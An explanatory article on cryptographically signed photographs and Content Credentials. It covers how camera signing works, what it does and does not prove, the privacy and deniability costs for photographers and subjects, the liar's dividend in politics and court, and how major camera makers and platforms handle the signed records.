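# Signed photographs and deniability: proving that a picture is real, and what the proof costs in privacy

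## What a signed photograph proves and what deniability means

A signed photograph is a digital picture that carries a short block of data, computed inside the camera, that lets anyone check that the picture came from a genuine device and has not changed since. Signed photographs are part of the wider subject of image provenance, the record of where an image came from and what people and software did to it afterwards.

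Human rights groups were asking for such pictures well before AI could produce a convincing photograph. Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, recalls that about fifteen years ago people kept dismissing real footage from places like Syria as fake. His organisation, WITNESS, responded by building capture apps with the Guardian Project's software developers and arguing that every camera should have a "proof mode". WITNESS took the idea to the large technology companies, including Apple around 2016, but found it was too early. Image generators have since changed that. Leica, Sony and Nikon have built signing into cameras, and Google has built it into its Pixel phones, using an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). In September 2026 Apple introduced its own system, Apple Reference Image, on the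 iPhone 18 Pro.

The proof works on everyone who holds the file, including people the photographer or someone in the picture would rather not convince. Deniability is the ability to dispute a picture or message because no proof exists that would persuade a third party. Signing takes away some of that ability. How much, and from whom, depends on details of the cryptography that are easiest to see in a single case.

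### One photograph, from factory to viewer

Suppose a woman photographs a street protest as police charge the march. A man in a green jacket is running in the foreground, facing the camera. Her camera signs its pictures.

At the factory, a chip in the camera drew a very large random number, the private or secret key, and computed a second number from it, the public key. The computation is quick, but nobody has a practical way to reverse it, so the public key can be shared freely. The private key has to stay inside secure hardware, an isolated part of a chip that can sign with the key but has no command for reading it out. Makers differ in how the key gets there. *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox* (Husain and Nguyen, 2026) describes Apple's system, in which the image sensor generates its own key pair and, according to Apple, never releases the private key. Starling Lab's *Authenticated Camera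 Capture* describes a prototype for Canon cameras in which the factory programs a unique private key into each camera. A key that comes from outside has existed, at least briefly, somewhere other than the camera, and a thief could try to steal it there too.

A forger can make a key pair as easily as a factory can, so a public key alone doesn't show that a picture came from a genuine camera. The manufacturer therefore issues a certificate, a signed statement that the key belongs to one of its cameras. Someone must also vouch for the manufacturer. *Solutions to Deepfakes* (Vilesov, Tian and colleagues, 2024) gives this job to a certificate authority, which vets each manufacturer and keeps a list of the keys that viewers should accept. A viewer who doesn't trust the authority has no reason to trust the manufacturer's certificate, the camera or the picture.

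When the woman presses the shutter, the camera computes a hash of the picture, a short fingerprint of the file. Under the common SHA-256 function the fingerprint is 256 bits long whatever the size of the photograph, and changing one pixel flips about half of those bits. The camera then combines the hash with its private key to produce the signature. NIST (2009), the US standards agency, describes the same two steps, hash first and sign second, for digital signatures in general. Write *m* for the picture and its embedded data, *sk* for the private key and *pk* for the public key:

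h = H(m)

σ = Sign(sk, h)

A viewer who later has a copy *m′* of the file tests whether Verify(pk, H(m′), σ) is true. The test fails if *m′* differs from *m* in a single signed bit. Anyone with the file can still see the man in the green jacket, because signing does not hide the picture. Husain and Nguyen make this point about Apple's sensor, whose signature authenticates the raw pixels but does not encrypt them.

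The owner of a camera can set its clock to any hour, so the time of a picture needs separate proof. A timestamp service can provide it by issuing signed tokens that contain the service's own time. Apple (2026) uses two tokens. The phone fetches one about every 15 minutes and keeps the latest. Since that token did not exist before its stated time, a picture signed together with it cannot be older. After the shot, the phone requests a second token, which fixes the latest time at which the picture can have been taken. If the woman's phone held a token from 14:05 and received the next at 14:13, she took the picture between those times. If somebody had jammed the mobile network until evening, the second token might read 19:40. The proof would still hold, but it would only show that the police charged at some point between 14:05 and 19:40.

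Altered software on the phone could still pass a false picture to a genuine signing key. Attestation addresses this by having the device sign a statement about its own state, such as which software it is running. *Signing Right Away* (2025), a design for a signing camera, attaches such a statement to each image along with the hash, so that a viewer can see evidence that the path from sensor to signature was protected. However, attestation identifies a program without showing how it behaves. Husain and Nguyen built two servers that passed the same attestation check and returned identical pictures, but one secretly kept data from which the researchers could rebuild a small version of each photograph.

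The woman sends her picture to a news agency, where an editor crops it, brightens it and adds a caption. Starling Lab calls such changes routine and ethical because they don't alter the facts of the scene. But they change the hash, so the camera's signature no longer matches the published version. The agency can either publish the untouched original alongside the edited version or use editing software that adds another signed record of what the editor did.

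To check a photograph, a viewer's software hashes the file, tests the signature with the public key, follows the certificate up to an authority on its list, and looks for a revocation, a public withdrawal of trust. Revocation exists because keys leak and devices break. A maker can revoke a whole device or, in Apple's case, a single photograph; Tsai (2026), in *Apple Reference Image*, quotes the company's reason, that "no security system is perfect". A picture that passed the check when it was published can therefore fail later, even if the file is unchanged, because the device or the photograph has since been revoked.

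### What a valid signature leaves open

When every step succeeds, the viewer knows that something with access to this private key signed exactly these bits. With good timestamps, the viewer also knows roughly when. Anything else people conclude from a verified photograph depends on further assumptions, mostly about the scene in front of the camera.

The signature is just as valid if the police and the marchers were actors, or if the caption puts the charge in the wrong city. Including the caption in the signed block only records which key signed it. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) shows that a signed record crediting a human author can pass every cryptographic test even though an AI model made the pixels. Writing from inside Microsoft, a co-founder of C2PA, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) state in *Media Integrity and Authentication*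 that validated provenance does not prove the content is true, and that viewers can trust a picture only as much as they trust its signer. A signature also cannot recover what nobody recorded, as *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) notes. If a marcher threw a bottle ten seconds before the charge and the woman was looking the other way, her authentic picture will mislead.

Recapture, which takes no skill, means photographing a fake image with a camera that signs its pictures. Vilesov and colleagues generated a synthetic image and photographed it with ProofMode, an app that implements the C2PA standard, and the result passed verification. The signature was valid because the app really had captured the light in front of it, even though that light came from a fake. The app stood in for camera hardware, but better key storage would not have helped, since nobody stole a key or altered a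 file. A depth sensor might help by detecting that the subject is a flat screen. But paintings, murals and documents are flat too, and people have good reasons to photograph them. Vilesov and colleagues suggest telling viewers whether the subject was flat or three-dimensional and letting them judge.

A signature covers only the data that went into the hash, and some formats leave parts of the file out. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) criticises C2PA because its guarantee of file integrity does not extend to an "exclusion range" of bit positions, which somebody could alter without invalidating the signature. A valid signature also doesn't necessarily mean that the camera took the picture. A thief who extracts the camera's key can sign any file with it, and an attacker can feed false pixels into a phone that signs only at the end of its image processing. The second attack is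 Apple's main argument for signing at the sensor.

### Three things a person may want to deny

Cryptographers usually treat a signature's power to persuade others as a virtue. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* uses the term non-repudiation for the recipient's ability to use a signature as evidence to show a third party who signed the data. Private messaging apps such as Signal aim for the opposite. *Real World Deniability in Messaging* (Collins, Colombo and Huguenin-Dumittan, 2023) illustrates this by quoting Signal's founder, Moxie Marlinspike, on a recipient who can be certain who wrote a message but "can't prove to anyone else" who did. A signed photograph has no chosen recipient, and anyone who obtains a copy can check the signature.

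People may want to deny at least three facts about the protest picture. The man in the green jacket may want to deny that it is real, saying that he was at home and someone invented the scene. The woman may want to deny that she took it, and also that it came from the same phone as the birthday pictures on her public profile. *On the Credibility of Deniable Communication in Court* (Leiken and Park, 2025) explains that computer scientists already separate denying the content of a message from denying its authorship. For photographs, denying a shared source should be treated separately too, because linking pictures to the same phone often reveals who took them.

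If the camera signs every picture with one key and includes no name, every picture still shows the same public key. Once the woman posts a signed birthday picture under her own name, anyone who compares the keys knows who photographed the police. Paquin (2026) points out in *Privacy for C2PA signers* that reusing a certificate ties all its signatures to one entity, even when the certificate identifies nobody. So anonymity (the signature does not show who took the picture) is easily lost without unlinkability (an observer cannot tell whether two pictures came from the same device).

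Google and Apple achieve unlinkability in nearly opposite ways. Google's Pixel 10 uses a new certificate for each picture, so no two match. Apple has its own service sign every finished Reference Image, so the signature identifies Apple, whoever took the photograph. Both methods stop an outside observer from linking pictures, but the company may still be able to. Paquin notes that the issuer of one-use certificates can still recognise each one it issued. Apple's revocation service keeps a private record of which sensor took which photograph, according to a passage quoted in Schneier (2026), *Apple's Verified Photography System*. Schneier overlooks the difference between outsiders and the company when he summarises the system as verifying that several images came from the same iPhone, since Apple's published requirement is that no outsider can do this. Paquin has prototyped two stronger methods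 that hide the signer even from the issuer. One uses zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true and reveal nothing more.

Anonymity and unlinkability protect the woman's two denials, but they don't help the man in the green jacket with his. Even in the strongest of Paquin's designs, a viewer can confirm that nobody has modified the picture and that a trusted authority certified the signer, because a design without those checks would have no purpose. The privacy protections may even make his position worse. A photographer who knows that signing will not expose her has less reason to switch it off, and if she stays anonymous, he cannot question her about where she stood or what happened before she raised the camera.

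How much he loses is open to argument. Leiken and Park point out that evidence has always been forgeable and that courts have never required evidence that can't be forged. Judges and juries weigh witnesses, corroboration and the way an item came to light. They generally admit letters and photographs unless someone offers a concrete reason to doubt the particular item, and the mere possibility of forgery does not count as one. Leiken and Park review surveys of US and Swiss decisions, which found that judges routinely admitted chat transcripts from apps with deniable cryptography. On that evidence, "anyone could have faked it" was never much of a defence in court, and a signature takes away less than the cryptography alone would suggest. It still makes denial harder, because the man must now explain how a fake came to carry a valid signature. Stolen keys and photographed screens are possible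 answers, but they sound far-fetched to most people. He probably loses more outside court, where a mere denial used to go further because an employer or an online crowd decides quickly and nobody calls an expert.

### Photographer, subject, viewer, authority

The woman wants people to believe her picture without learning who she is. Photographers who sell their work usually want their names on it. Paquin describes a case in between, in which a photographer of human rights abuses is willing to show that she works for a trusted news agency. The agency prefers not to know which of its photographers took the picture, so that no government can compel it to identify her.

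The person photographed had no part in the decision to sign, and their interest depends on what the picture shows. A marcher who could lose a job over the picture wants to be able to deny it, while one whose arm was broken wants the strongest possible proof. The policeman who broke the arm is also in the photograph and would like to call it a fake, relying on the public's knowledge that convincing fakes exist (the "liar's dividend"). A signature weakens his denial and the first marcher's equally.

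Viewers want to know whether to believe a photograph, and more information nearly always helps them decide, including the photographer's name and exact position. Their interest conflicts directly with the photographer's.

A hostile authority, such as a government, a police force, an armed group or perhaps an employer, may want to find the photographer, and linkable signatures help it do so. It may also want to identify marchers, for which it needs only their faces, or to discredit pictures of its own violence, which a signature makes harder. Whether the proof of authenticity adds to its power over the marchers depends on whom it has to persuade. Secret police who arrest people on suspicion don't need a cryptographic proof. But if they must convince a judge, or persuade a foreign government to return an exile, a proof backed by a camera company can help them, particularly if nobody would take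 their word.

### How much a signature should move a viewer

A signature is neither worthless nor conclusive, and simple arithmetic shows what its weight depends on. Call a photograph real if a camera recorded an actual scene and nobody changed the result, and fake otherwise, with photographed screens among the fakes. The rule for updating a belief is then

odds of real after the check = odds before × P(signature | real) / P(signature | fake)

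where the fraction compares how often real pictures carry a valid signature with how often fakes do. The numbers that follow are illustrative, not measurements. Suppose 200 of every 1,000 real photographs carry a valid signature, and 1 of every 1,000 fakes. The factor is 0.2 / 0.001 = 200. A viewer who began undecided, at even odds, should now put the chance that the picture is real at 99.5%. One who began sceptical, giving it a one in ten chance, should arrive at about 96%.

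If 20 in 1,000 fakes carry a signature, the factor falls to 0.2 / 0.02 = 10. The sceptical viewer now puts the chance that the photograph is real at only 53%, although the photograph and its signature are the same as before.

For a missing signature, the fraction is the share of real pictures that are unsigned divided by the share of fakes that are unsigned. If 20% of real photographs are signed, it is 0.8 / 0.999, or about 0.8, so a missing signature barely matters. If 95% are signed, it is 0.05 / 0.999, or about 0.05.

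| Real photos signed | Fakes signed | Factor if signed | Factor if unsigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1% | 200 | 0.80 |
| 20% | 2% | 10 | 0.82 |
| 95% | 0.1% | 950 | 0.05 |
| 95% | 2% | 47.5 | 0.05 |

A signature's value as evidence depends heavily on the small share of fakes that are signed. If that share rises from one in a thousand to twenty in a thousand, the value falls by a factor of twenty. A single extracted key can cause such a rise, since its holder can sign as many fakes as he likes until somebody revokes it. The average share also probably makes the system look better than it is, because most fakes are jokes and advertisements whose makers would never bother with a signature. Someone who fabricates a police charge to start a riot has every reason to find a signing camera and a good screen, so the signed share is likely to be higher among the fakes that matter most.

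How much a missing signature should count against a picture depends almost entirely on how many other photographers sign theirs. Suppose a viewer is 90% confident that an unsigned picture of the protest is real. If a fifth of real photographs are signed, the missing signature should lower that confidence to 88%. If 95% are signed, it should lower it to 31%. The ACLU of Florida warns that once signing is standard, media without a credential would be flagged as "untrusted", and the large vendors would in effect decide what counts as authentic. Young and colleagues, who favour signing, also worry that legitimate pictures without provenance will be discredited. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* says, more mildly, that missing credentials leave a picture's origin unresolved. That is about right when a fifth of real photographs are signed, but too generous when 95% are, because a missing signature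 is then real evidence against the picture.

A missing signature is evidence, though, only if the 95% applies to the picture in question, and there are two reasons to doubt that it would. First, signed records can disappear when somebody takes a screenshot or a platform converts the file. If half of all signatures were lost on the way to the viewer, only 47.5% of real pictures would arrive signed, and the factor for an unsigned one would be about 0.53. Second, photographers at protests have more cause than most to fear being traced, so they may be more likely to leave signing switched off. If only a fifth of them sign while nearly everyone else does, the right factor for the woman's unsigned picture is 0.8, and a viewer who applies the general figure of 0.05 will put the odds that it is real sixteen times too low.

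## Calling a real photograph fake

The policeman who broke a marcher's arm can say that the protest picture is fake, and he may not need any evidence. Two American law professors, Chesney and Citron (2019), explained why in *Deep Fakes*, before image generators could have made such a picture. The paper surveys the harms of deepfakes, which it defines as highly realistic false images, video and audio. Most of those harms arise when people believe in events that never happened. The last one listed arises when someone denies an event that did happen, and the audience, knowing how good fakes have become, gives him the benefit of the doubt. Chesney and Citron named this benefit the liar's dividend and argued that it grows "in proportion to success in educating the public" about fakes, so a campaign that teaches people to distrust fake pictures also makes it easier for guilty people to deny what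 real ones show.

A liar who only denies that a recording is real creates no new file to examine. A liar could also fabricate a recording that contradicts the real one. Chesney and Citron thought this risky because an expert might expose the forgery, but less risky when the accusers have no access to an expert.

If cameras signed their photographs, the liar's dividend would probably survive mainly for unsigned ones. Suppose that warnings about fakes lower a viewer's initial confidence in a news photograph from 90% to 60%. If the picture carries a valid signature that multiplies the odds it is real by 200, the viewer ends at 99.7% instead of 99.9%, so the warnings hardly matter. If the picture has no signature, and this multiplies the odds by 0.8, the viewer ends at 55% instead of 88%. Once most cameras sign their pictures, a liar can also ask why this one is unsigned.

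### Denials in public life

Politicians dismissed photographs as fake well before they could blame AI. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) recounts that after images of police violence in Catalonia spread in 2017, Spain's foreign minister, Alfonso Dastis, said he had seen fake photos dating back to 2012 and that people should be patient. In the quoted remark he named no particular image, so nobody could refute him by checking one. A trusted timestamp could have shown that a given picture was not from 2012, but it would not have cleared the other pictures under suspicion.

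On 7 August 2024 Kamala Harris, then US vice-president and Democratic presidential candidate, held a rally at Detroit's airport. Four days later her opponent, Donald Trump, wrote on Truth Social, his social network, that nobody had been waiting at her plane and that she had used AI to create the crowd in a photograph. He pointed to the plane's shiny surface, which did not seem to reflect any people. Her campaign replied that a member of its staff had taken the photograph. Thousands of people had been there, and news agencies had photographed and filmed the same crowd from other positions, so reporters could quickly show that the claim was false. A signature on the staff member's picture would have added little to that evidence. It could matter more for the woman at the protest, who may have had the only camera on the street.

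On 2 September 2025, President Trump said that a widely shared video of somebody throwing a black bag from an upper window of the White House was probably AI. His press team had already indicated to reporters that the video was real and showed a contractor doing maintenance. Trump added that if something really bad happened, he might just have to blame AI. The incident was trivial, but politicians rarely talk so openly about blaming AI to avoid responsibility.

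Novak (2026), in *That's Not Natalie Harp With President Trump. But Is It AI?*, reports that Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, posted a photograph over Thanksgiving weekend in November 2026. Many people called it fake because it contained SynthID, an invisible watermark that some AI image tools leave in their output. Khanna explained that he had used AI to censor some family photos in the shot. Many people still did not believe him. The watermark correctly showed that an AI tool had processed the file, but not whether the tool had generated the whole picture or only covered a few details in a real one. Khanna could have proved his account by publishing a signed original, but that would have exposed the family photos he wanted to hide.

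Viewers who use a detector to settle such a dispute may do no better. Novak ran a viral fake picture of Trump through ZeroGPT, one of the first tools people find when they search for a way to spot fakes, and it rated the picture "93% real". Someone who wants to dismiss a genuine photograph can probably also find a tool that rates it as fake.

### What the experiments measured

Anecdotes can't show whether a denial changes anyone's mind, so three political scientists, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, tested it in five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant saw a report of a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had made insensitive or embarrassing remarks. Some read the report as text. In two of the studies, others watched the original clip, roughly ten seconds long, and the researchers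 made the text version from its transcript so that the words matched.

In most of the studies the politician then either said nothing or issued a statement, which the researchers had written, claiming that the story was false. One version of the statement played on how hard it has become to know what is true, a strategy that Schiff and colleagues call informational uncertainty. The other blamed political enemies and appealed to supporters, which they call oppositional rallying. Participants then said how far they would support the politician, defend him or her against critics, vote for the politician and donate. The researchers combined the four answers into an index and compared each group that had seen a denial with the group that had seen silence:

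effect = (average support after denial − average support after silence) / standard deviation of support

with adjustments for party, age, education and similar traits. Political psychologists consider an effect of 0.1 small and 0.2 medium.

| Study | Scandal shown as | Denial stressing uncertainty | Denial blaming opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021, 2,503 people | Text | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| February 2021, 2,503 people | Video | Not significant | Not significant |
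| November 2022, 4,432 people | Text | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| November 2022, 4,432 people | Video | Not significant | 0.14 |
| Four studies pooled | Text | 0.17 | 0.21 |

For text, the liar's dividend is real and not tiny. In the first study, 44% of those who read about the scandal and saw no reply said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who also saw a denial. Schiff and colleagues had expected the politician's own party to be the most forgiving. It was when the denial blamed opponents, with an effect of 0.28, but the effect was still 0.17 among people from the other party.

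Denials were mostly ineffective against video, with no significant gain in three of the four tests. In 2021, the difference between text and video was statistically significant for both kinds of denial, though only just. In November 2022, right after the midterm elections, a denial that blamed opponents did work against video. Schiff and colleagues suggest that the election may have sharpened party loyalty, or that people had learned about deepfakes. In the 2021 study, 22% of participants had never heard of them, compared with 8% in 2022. They also acknowledge that the comparison between text and video is flawed, because politicians in the video condition claimed that somebody had made a deepfake, while those in the text condition only denied the story. The bolder claim may have been harder to believe.

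None of the five studies used a still photograph. A photograph shows a scene, as video does, but it has no voice or movement, and people have known for generations that photographs can mislead. Photographs are probably easier to deny than video and harder to deny than text, but that is a guess. The video results are also out of date, because participants answered before most people had tried an image or video generator. If familiarity with fakes explains the 2022 exception, video should be easier to deny now.

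A separate study in October 2021, with 2,996 people, fits the theory less well. It compared a claim of misinformation with an apology and with a plain denial that never mentioned fake news. Claiming misinformation beat apologising by 0.10 standard deviations, but it beat the plain denial by only 0.06, a difference that could easily be chance. If lying about fakes works no better than ordinary lying, much of the dividend is older than deepfakes and would remain without them. Schiff and colleagues acknowledge this, but note that plain denials may also have become more persuasive now that people know about fakes. Their design can't separate the two explanations.

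It is also unclear whether the denials worked by changing what people believed. In the last study, when the researchers asked whether the politician "really said" the words, 44% of those who had seen no reply believed so, compared with 36% and 35% of those who had seen the two denials. Belief was lower after a denial even though a careful reader should learn very little from one, since a guilty politician would deny the story too. In three earlier studies, which used a vaguer question about belief, support rose but belief in the scandal did not measurably fall. The vaguer question may have missed a change in belief, or some people may accept an excuse without believing it.

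When a fact-check rejecting the politician's claim followed the denial, the gain in support disappeared. A valid signature might have the same effect, and sooner than a journalist's fact-check could. But the gain in that study was only 0.08 standard deviations without the fact-check, and of borderline significance, so there was little to remove. Survey participants were also shown the fact-check, while a voter who likes the politician may never see the correction.

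### When the person denying is the victim

A teacher whose former partner has posted an intimate photograph of her may also say that the picture is fake, and so may a man whom a blackmailer threatens to expose to his family. The public has no right to know whether those pictures are real. Doubt helps protect the people in them, and may be their only quick defence, because nobody can recall a picture once it has spread.

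The political experiments lend this argument some indirect support. If people can accept an excuse without believing it, a denial may help mainly by giving people who are already sympathetic a reason to carry on as before. A head teacher who wants to keep a good member of staff can accept "it's AI" without looking closely at the picture. A valid signature removes that option, because anyone who wants the teacher gone can prove the picture is real. The teacher may well have supplied that proof herself, since if her phone signs pictures by default and she sent her partner the original file, he has her signed photograph. A blackmailer has every reason to keep that file intact.

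How much the excuse is worth depends on what does the damage. Write *q* for the probability that the people who matter to her believe the picture, *B* for the harm that follows if they do, and *S* for the harm that she suffers whether or not anyone believes it. Her expected loss is

L = qB + S

A denial lowers *q* but does not change *S*. In an invented example where *B* is 60 and *S* is 40, a denial that lowers *q* from 0.95 to 0.5 reduces her loss from 97 to 70. If *B* is 20 and *S* is 80 instead, the same denial reduces her loss only from 99 to 90.

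Synthetic sexual images suggest that *S* can be very large. In April 2018 somebody circulated a fake pornographic video with the face of Rana Ayyub, an Indian investigative journalist. She wrote later that year that she had gone to hospital with palpitations and anxiety, and had censored herself online afterwards. Her harassers could enjoy sending her the video without believing it. Debunking a fake doesn't undo all of its effects, even when the image isn't sexual. Chesney and Citron describe how someone altered a picture of a survivor of the Parkland school shooting so that she seemed to be tearing up the US Constitution instead of a shooting target. The original was already in wide circulation and journalists exposed the fake, but many people still believed it. Chesney and Citron also warn that detection tools may not protect a person when only a few people receive the picture. A blackmailer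 could, for example, send it to a single employer.

Image generators let the victim of a real leak claim that the picture is fake, but they also let blackmailers threaten more people, including those who never posed for a sexual picture. The FBI warned in June 2023 that criminals were taking ordinary photographs from social media, turning them into sexual images and demanding money.

Signing can't help both women shown in synthetic intimate pictures and women whose real ones leak. A missing signature is persuasive evidence that a picture is fake only if nearly all genuine intimate pictures are signed. But if they are, a woman whose real picture leaks can no longer credibly claim that it is fake.

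Evidence that denial has rescued anyone is hard to find, partly because people would go on thinking the picture was fake if the denial succeeded. Cases that stay in dispute are easier to find. Schiff and colleagues mention disputes over whether sex videos that allegedly showed a Malaysian deputy minister and a Brazilian governor were deepfakes. The doubt protected the men if the videos were real, but prolonged the harm to them if the videos were fake. Claiming that a picture is fake probably helps some private victims a good deal, mostly those with sympathetic families and employers, and does little for those whose tormentors only want to humiliate them.

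### "Deepfake" as an objection in court

A court would require more from the man in the green jacket than his family or an online crowd would. In US federal courts, Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the party offering a photograph to present enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it is what the party claims. The judge does not have to be personally convinced. Testimony from someone who saw the scene is normally enough, though the jury can still decide that the photograph deserves no weight.

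Some lawyers and judges think this bar is too low now that anyone can make a deepfake. The committee that advises the federal judiciary on these rules has therefore drafted a new Rule 901(c), which its chair, Judge Jesse Furman, explains in the *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (May 2026). A party who objects that generative AI fabricated an item would have to present enough evidence to support a finding of fabrication. Only then would the other side have to persuade the judge that the item is more likely than not authentic. The objecting party would normally have to give notice before trial.

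Suppose a judge thinks there is a 40% chance that the protest photograph is genuine, but accepts that a reasonable juror could put it at 60%. She must admit it under the present rule, but under the draft she would exclude it if the man had first produced real evidence of fabrication. Eyewitness testimony would not ordinarily get it admitted under the draft, because the committee reasons that a person with knowledge of the scene may sincerely mistake a deepfake for a real photograph.

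Phone records that place the man across town, or an expert who finds traces of an image generator, might be enough to start the inquiry. It is less clear whether his own sworn statement that he was at home would be enough. If the inquiry does start, a signature would help the other side considerably. It could convince even a very sceptical judge that the photograph is more than 50% likely to be real, as the draft requires, though perhaps only just if forgers often get their fakes signed. The draft rule protects a rich defendant better than a poor one, because the man has to pay for his own expert.

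The committee's note accompanying the draft addresses the liar's dividend by name and argues that judges can already stop lawyers from telling juries that nothing they see can be trusted. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019) an appeals court upheld a judge's decision to exclude a demonstration of how easy it is to fake a text message, because the defence had not tried to connect it to the messages in the case. In *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021) a federal court in New York overturned a judgment for the defence because its lawyer had argued, without any basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured". If a policeman's lawyer made the same baseless argument about the protest picture, a court could overturn a verdict in the policeman's favour.

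Court challenges to evidence as a deepfake are still rare. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reports that only 15 of 931 federal judges surveyed (1.6%) had faced one. Esquire Solutions' *Federal Judges Set Bar for Deepfake Evidence Challenges* concludes from the same survey that an unsupported deepfake objection fails in most federal courtrooms. That fits earlier findings that courts want a concrete reason to doubt a particular item. But the survey can't measure how many fakes judges admitted because nobody objected.

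Because the number was low, the committee decided in May 2026 that no change to Rule 901 was warranted for now, but kept the draft ready in case the problem grew. It also wanted to hear from technologists. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, a submission from a lawyers' group, describes an October 2026 symposium on whether the rule is needed at all. OpenAI and Meta warned that month that deepfakes could cause problems for US courts. Even so, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's whole project on AI evidence.

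Keeping a draft ready may save less time than the committee hopes. A federal evidence rule must go through public comment, then the judiciary's Standing Committee, the Judicial Conference, the Supreme Court and Congress. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that a companion proposal on evidence openly produced by AI could not take effect for more than three years. That proposal had already been through a round of public comment, which Rule 901(c) has not.

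## Cameras that attach Content Credentials

Photographers can already buy cameras and phones that sign their pictures. Most of these devices, though not Apple's, follow the standard set by C2PA, an industry coalition that includes Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Sony. C2PA's public name for the signed records is Content Credentials. It published its first specification in December 2021 and has revised it about twice a year since.

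### From the shutter to the signature

Suppose the woman at the protest has a phone that follows the standard. Under the specification that C2PA (2026) published in January, when she presses the shutter, the phone first writes several assertions, which are labelled statements about the picture. One might give the camera model, the time and the GPS position. Another contains a thumbnail, a third records that a camera created the picture, and a fourth contains a hash of the image file.

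The phone then writes a claim, a short document that lists the assertions with a hash of each, and signs it. Assertions, claim and signature together make up the manifest, which the phone stores inside the JPEG file. If the assertions are a₁ to aₙ then, leaving out a few minor fields,

C = [H(a₁), H(a₂), …, H(aₙ)]

σ = Sign(sk, H(C))

One signature therefore protects every assertion. If somebody changes the GPS position in a₁, the hash of a₁ no longer matches the one in the claim. If they change the claim as well, the signature no longer verifies.

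The manifest also carries the signer's certificate. It uses X.509, the certificate format that websites use, because C2PA (2025) prefers existing standards to new ones. A viewer's software traces the certificate to the C2PA Trust List, which names the authorities that may certify cameras and software. Since version 2.0 of the C2PA specification, released in January 2024, the signer has normally been hardware or software rather than a person. The trust list is quite new. Slides by Quinn (2025) for IPTC, the news industry's standards body, give 1 January 2026 as the date for freezing an older, interim list, with existing certificates remaining valid.

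A signer does not vouch for everything it signs. The claim lists the signer's own assertions separately from those it only "gathered" from elsewhere. If the woman types that the police charged without warning, her phone should list her words as gathered, and the phone's maker takes no responsibility for them.

C2PA calls the hash of the image file a hard binding, because it ties the manifest to exactly one file. The manifest contains this hash and sits inside the file, so the phone can't hash the whole file without already having the result. C2PA therefore has the hash skip part of the file, called the exclusion range. Ideally this range would contain only the manifest, and C2PA advises makers to protect other metadata where they can. But the specification also lets them exclude the EXIF block, where cameras have long stored the time, place and settings of a shot.

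A hard binding fails as soon as a website resizes the picture, so C2PA also allows soft bindings, which survive such changes. A soft binding can be an invisible watermark in the pixels or a perceptual fingerprint, a short code computed from how the picture looks, so versions of the same picture get identical or similar codes. If a website removes the manifest, a viewer can use the watermark or fingerprint to look for a stored copy of it in an online repository. A match is weak proof, because two different pictures can share a fingerprint and an attacker can design a fake to match a genuine picture. C2PA forbids software from using a soft binding in place of a hard one.

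### What happens when an editor crops the picture

At the news agency, an editor opens the protest picture, crops away the left third and exports the result. The editing program leaves the phone's manifest unchanged and adds a second one, which contains a hard binding for the cropped file and a list of actions, such as opening and cropping. The second manifest also has an ingredient assertion, which points to the phone's manifest as the record of the picture the editor started from. If the agency's publishing system resizes the picture, it can add a third manifest in the same way. C2PA's implementation guidance recommends a new manifest only for significant events, such as an export, because signing takes time and each extra manifest makes checking harder.

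When a reader checks the published picture, her software starts with the newest manifest. It checks the manifest's hash, signature and certificate, then works backwards through the ingredients. It can also verify the phone's signature, because the phone's claim is still intact. But it can't check the phone's hash, because the reader doesn't have the original file.

After a photograph is cropped, the camera's signature proves only that the phone signed some picture. The reader has to trust the editing program's record that the published crop came from that picture. A hacked program could attach the phone's genuine manifest to a different photograph. The thumbnail in the phone's manifest offers some protection, because the reader can compare it with the published picture by eye. Otherwise, from the first edit onward, the reader has to trust the software company instead of the camera's maker,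 unless the agency also publishes the original.

The same thumbnail can reveal what an editor cropped out. If the editor cut away the left third to protect the man in the green jacket, the published file may still contain a small, signed picture of him. The editor can remove the thumbnail, but has to know it is there.

### Who signs, and what platforms do with the record

Leica sold the first camera with Content Credentials, the M11-P, in 2023. Nikon and Sony added signing to existing models through firmware, and Canon has announced support for its professional EOS R1 and EOS R5 Mark II. Nikon revoked the Z6III's certificate in November 2025, after Adam Horshack showed that the camera could be used to sign an AI image.

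Sony charges for signing. Its *Camera Authenticity Solution* lists a signature licence at $24.99 a year, for still pictures only. In December 2026, according to Stout in *Sony Camera Verify now widely available*, Sony also opened its checking service, Camera Verify, to individual photographers. To get a report, which appears at a public web address, a photographer must upload the picture to Sony. The report may include the result of a check that the subject was three-dimensional. She chooses most of what it discloses, though Sony requires some items. One report credit a month is free and 30 cost $7.99 a month, so the licence and the cheaper paid plan together cost about $121 a year. Many owners will presumably not pay, so a missing signature on a picture from a Sony camera is only weak evidence that the picture is fake.

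Google's Pixel 10, by contrast, attaches credentials by default to every JPEG taken with the phone's own camera app (Lynch and Hanna, 2025, *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust*). Google Photos adds a record whenever someone edits a picture with AI tools, and after other edits if the picture already had one. Google wants people to sort media into pictures with proof of how they were made and pictures without it. Lynch and Hanna cite research showing that labelling only AI images leads people to assume that every unlabelled image is real. Google's approach may instead lead people to distrust every picture without a record. Default signing also means that a stranger's snapshot of the man in the green jacket may well be signed even if the stranger has never heard of C2PA.

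Many pictures lose their manifests before they reach a viewer. Goedecke, a software engineer who writes about the standard, found that sending an image as a Facebook message and downloading it again removes the manifest. Most images on the internet have passed through a social media server at least once, and platforms have a financial reason to keep removing manifests, which add tens or hundreds of kilobytes to each file. At 100 kilobytes each, the manifests for a billion pictures would take up 100 terabytes, not counting backups.

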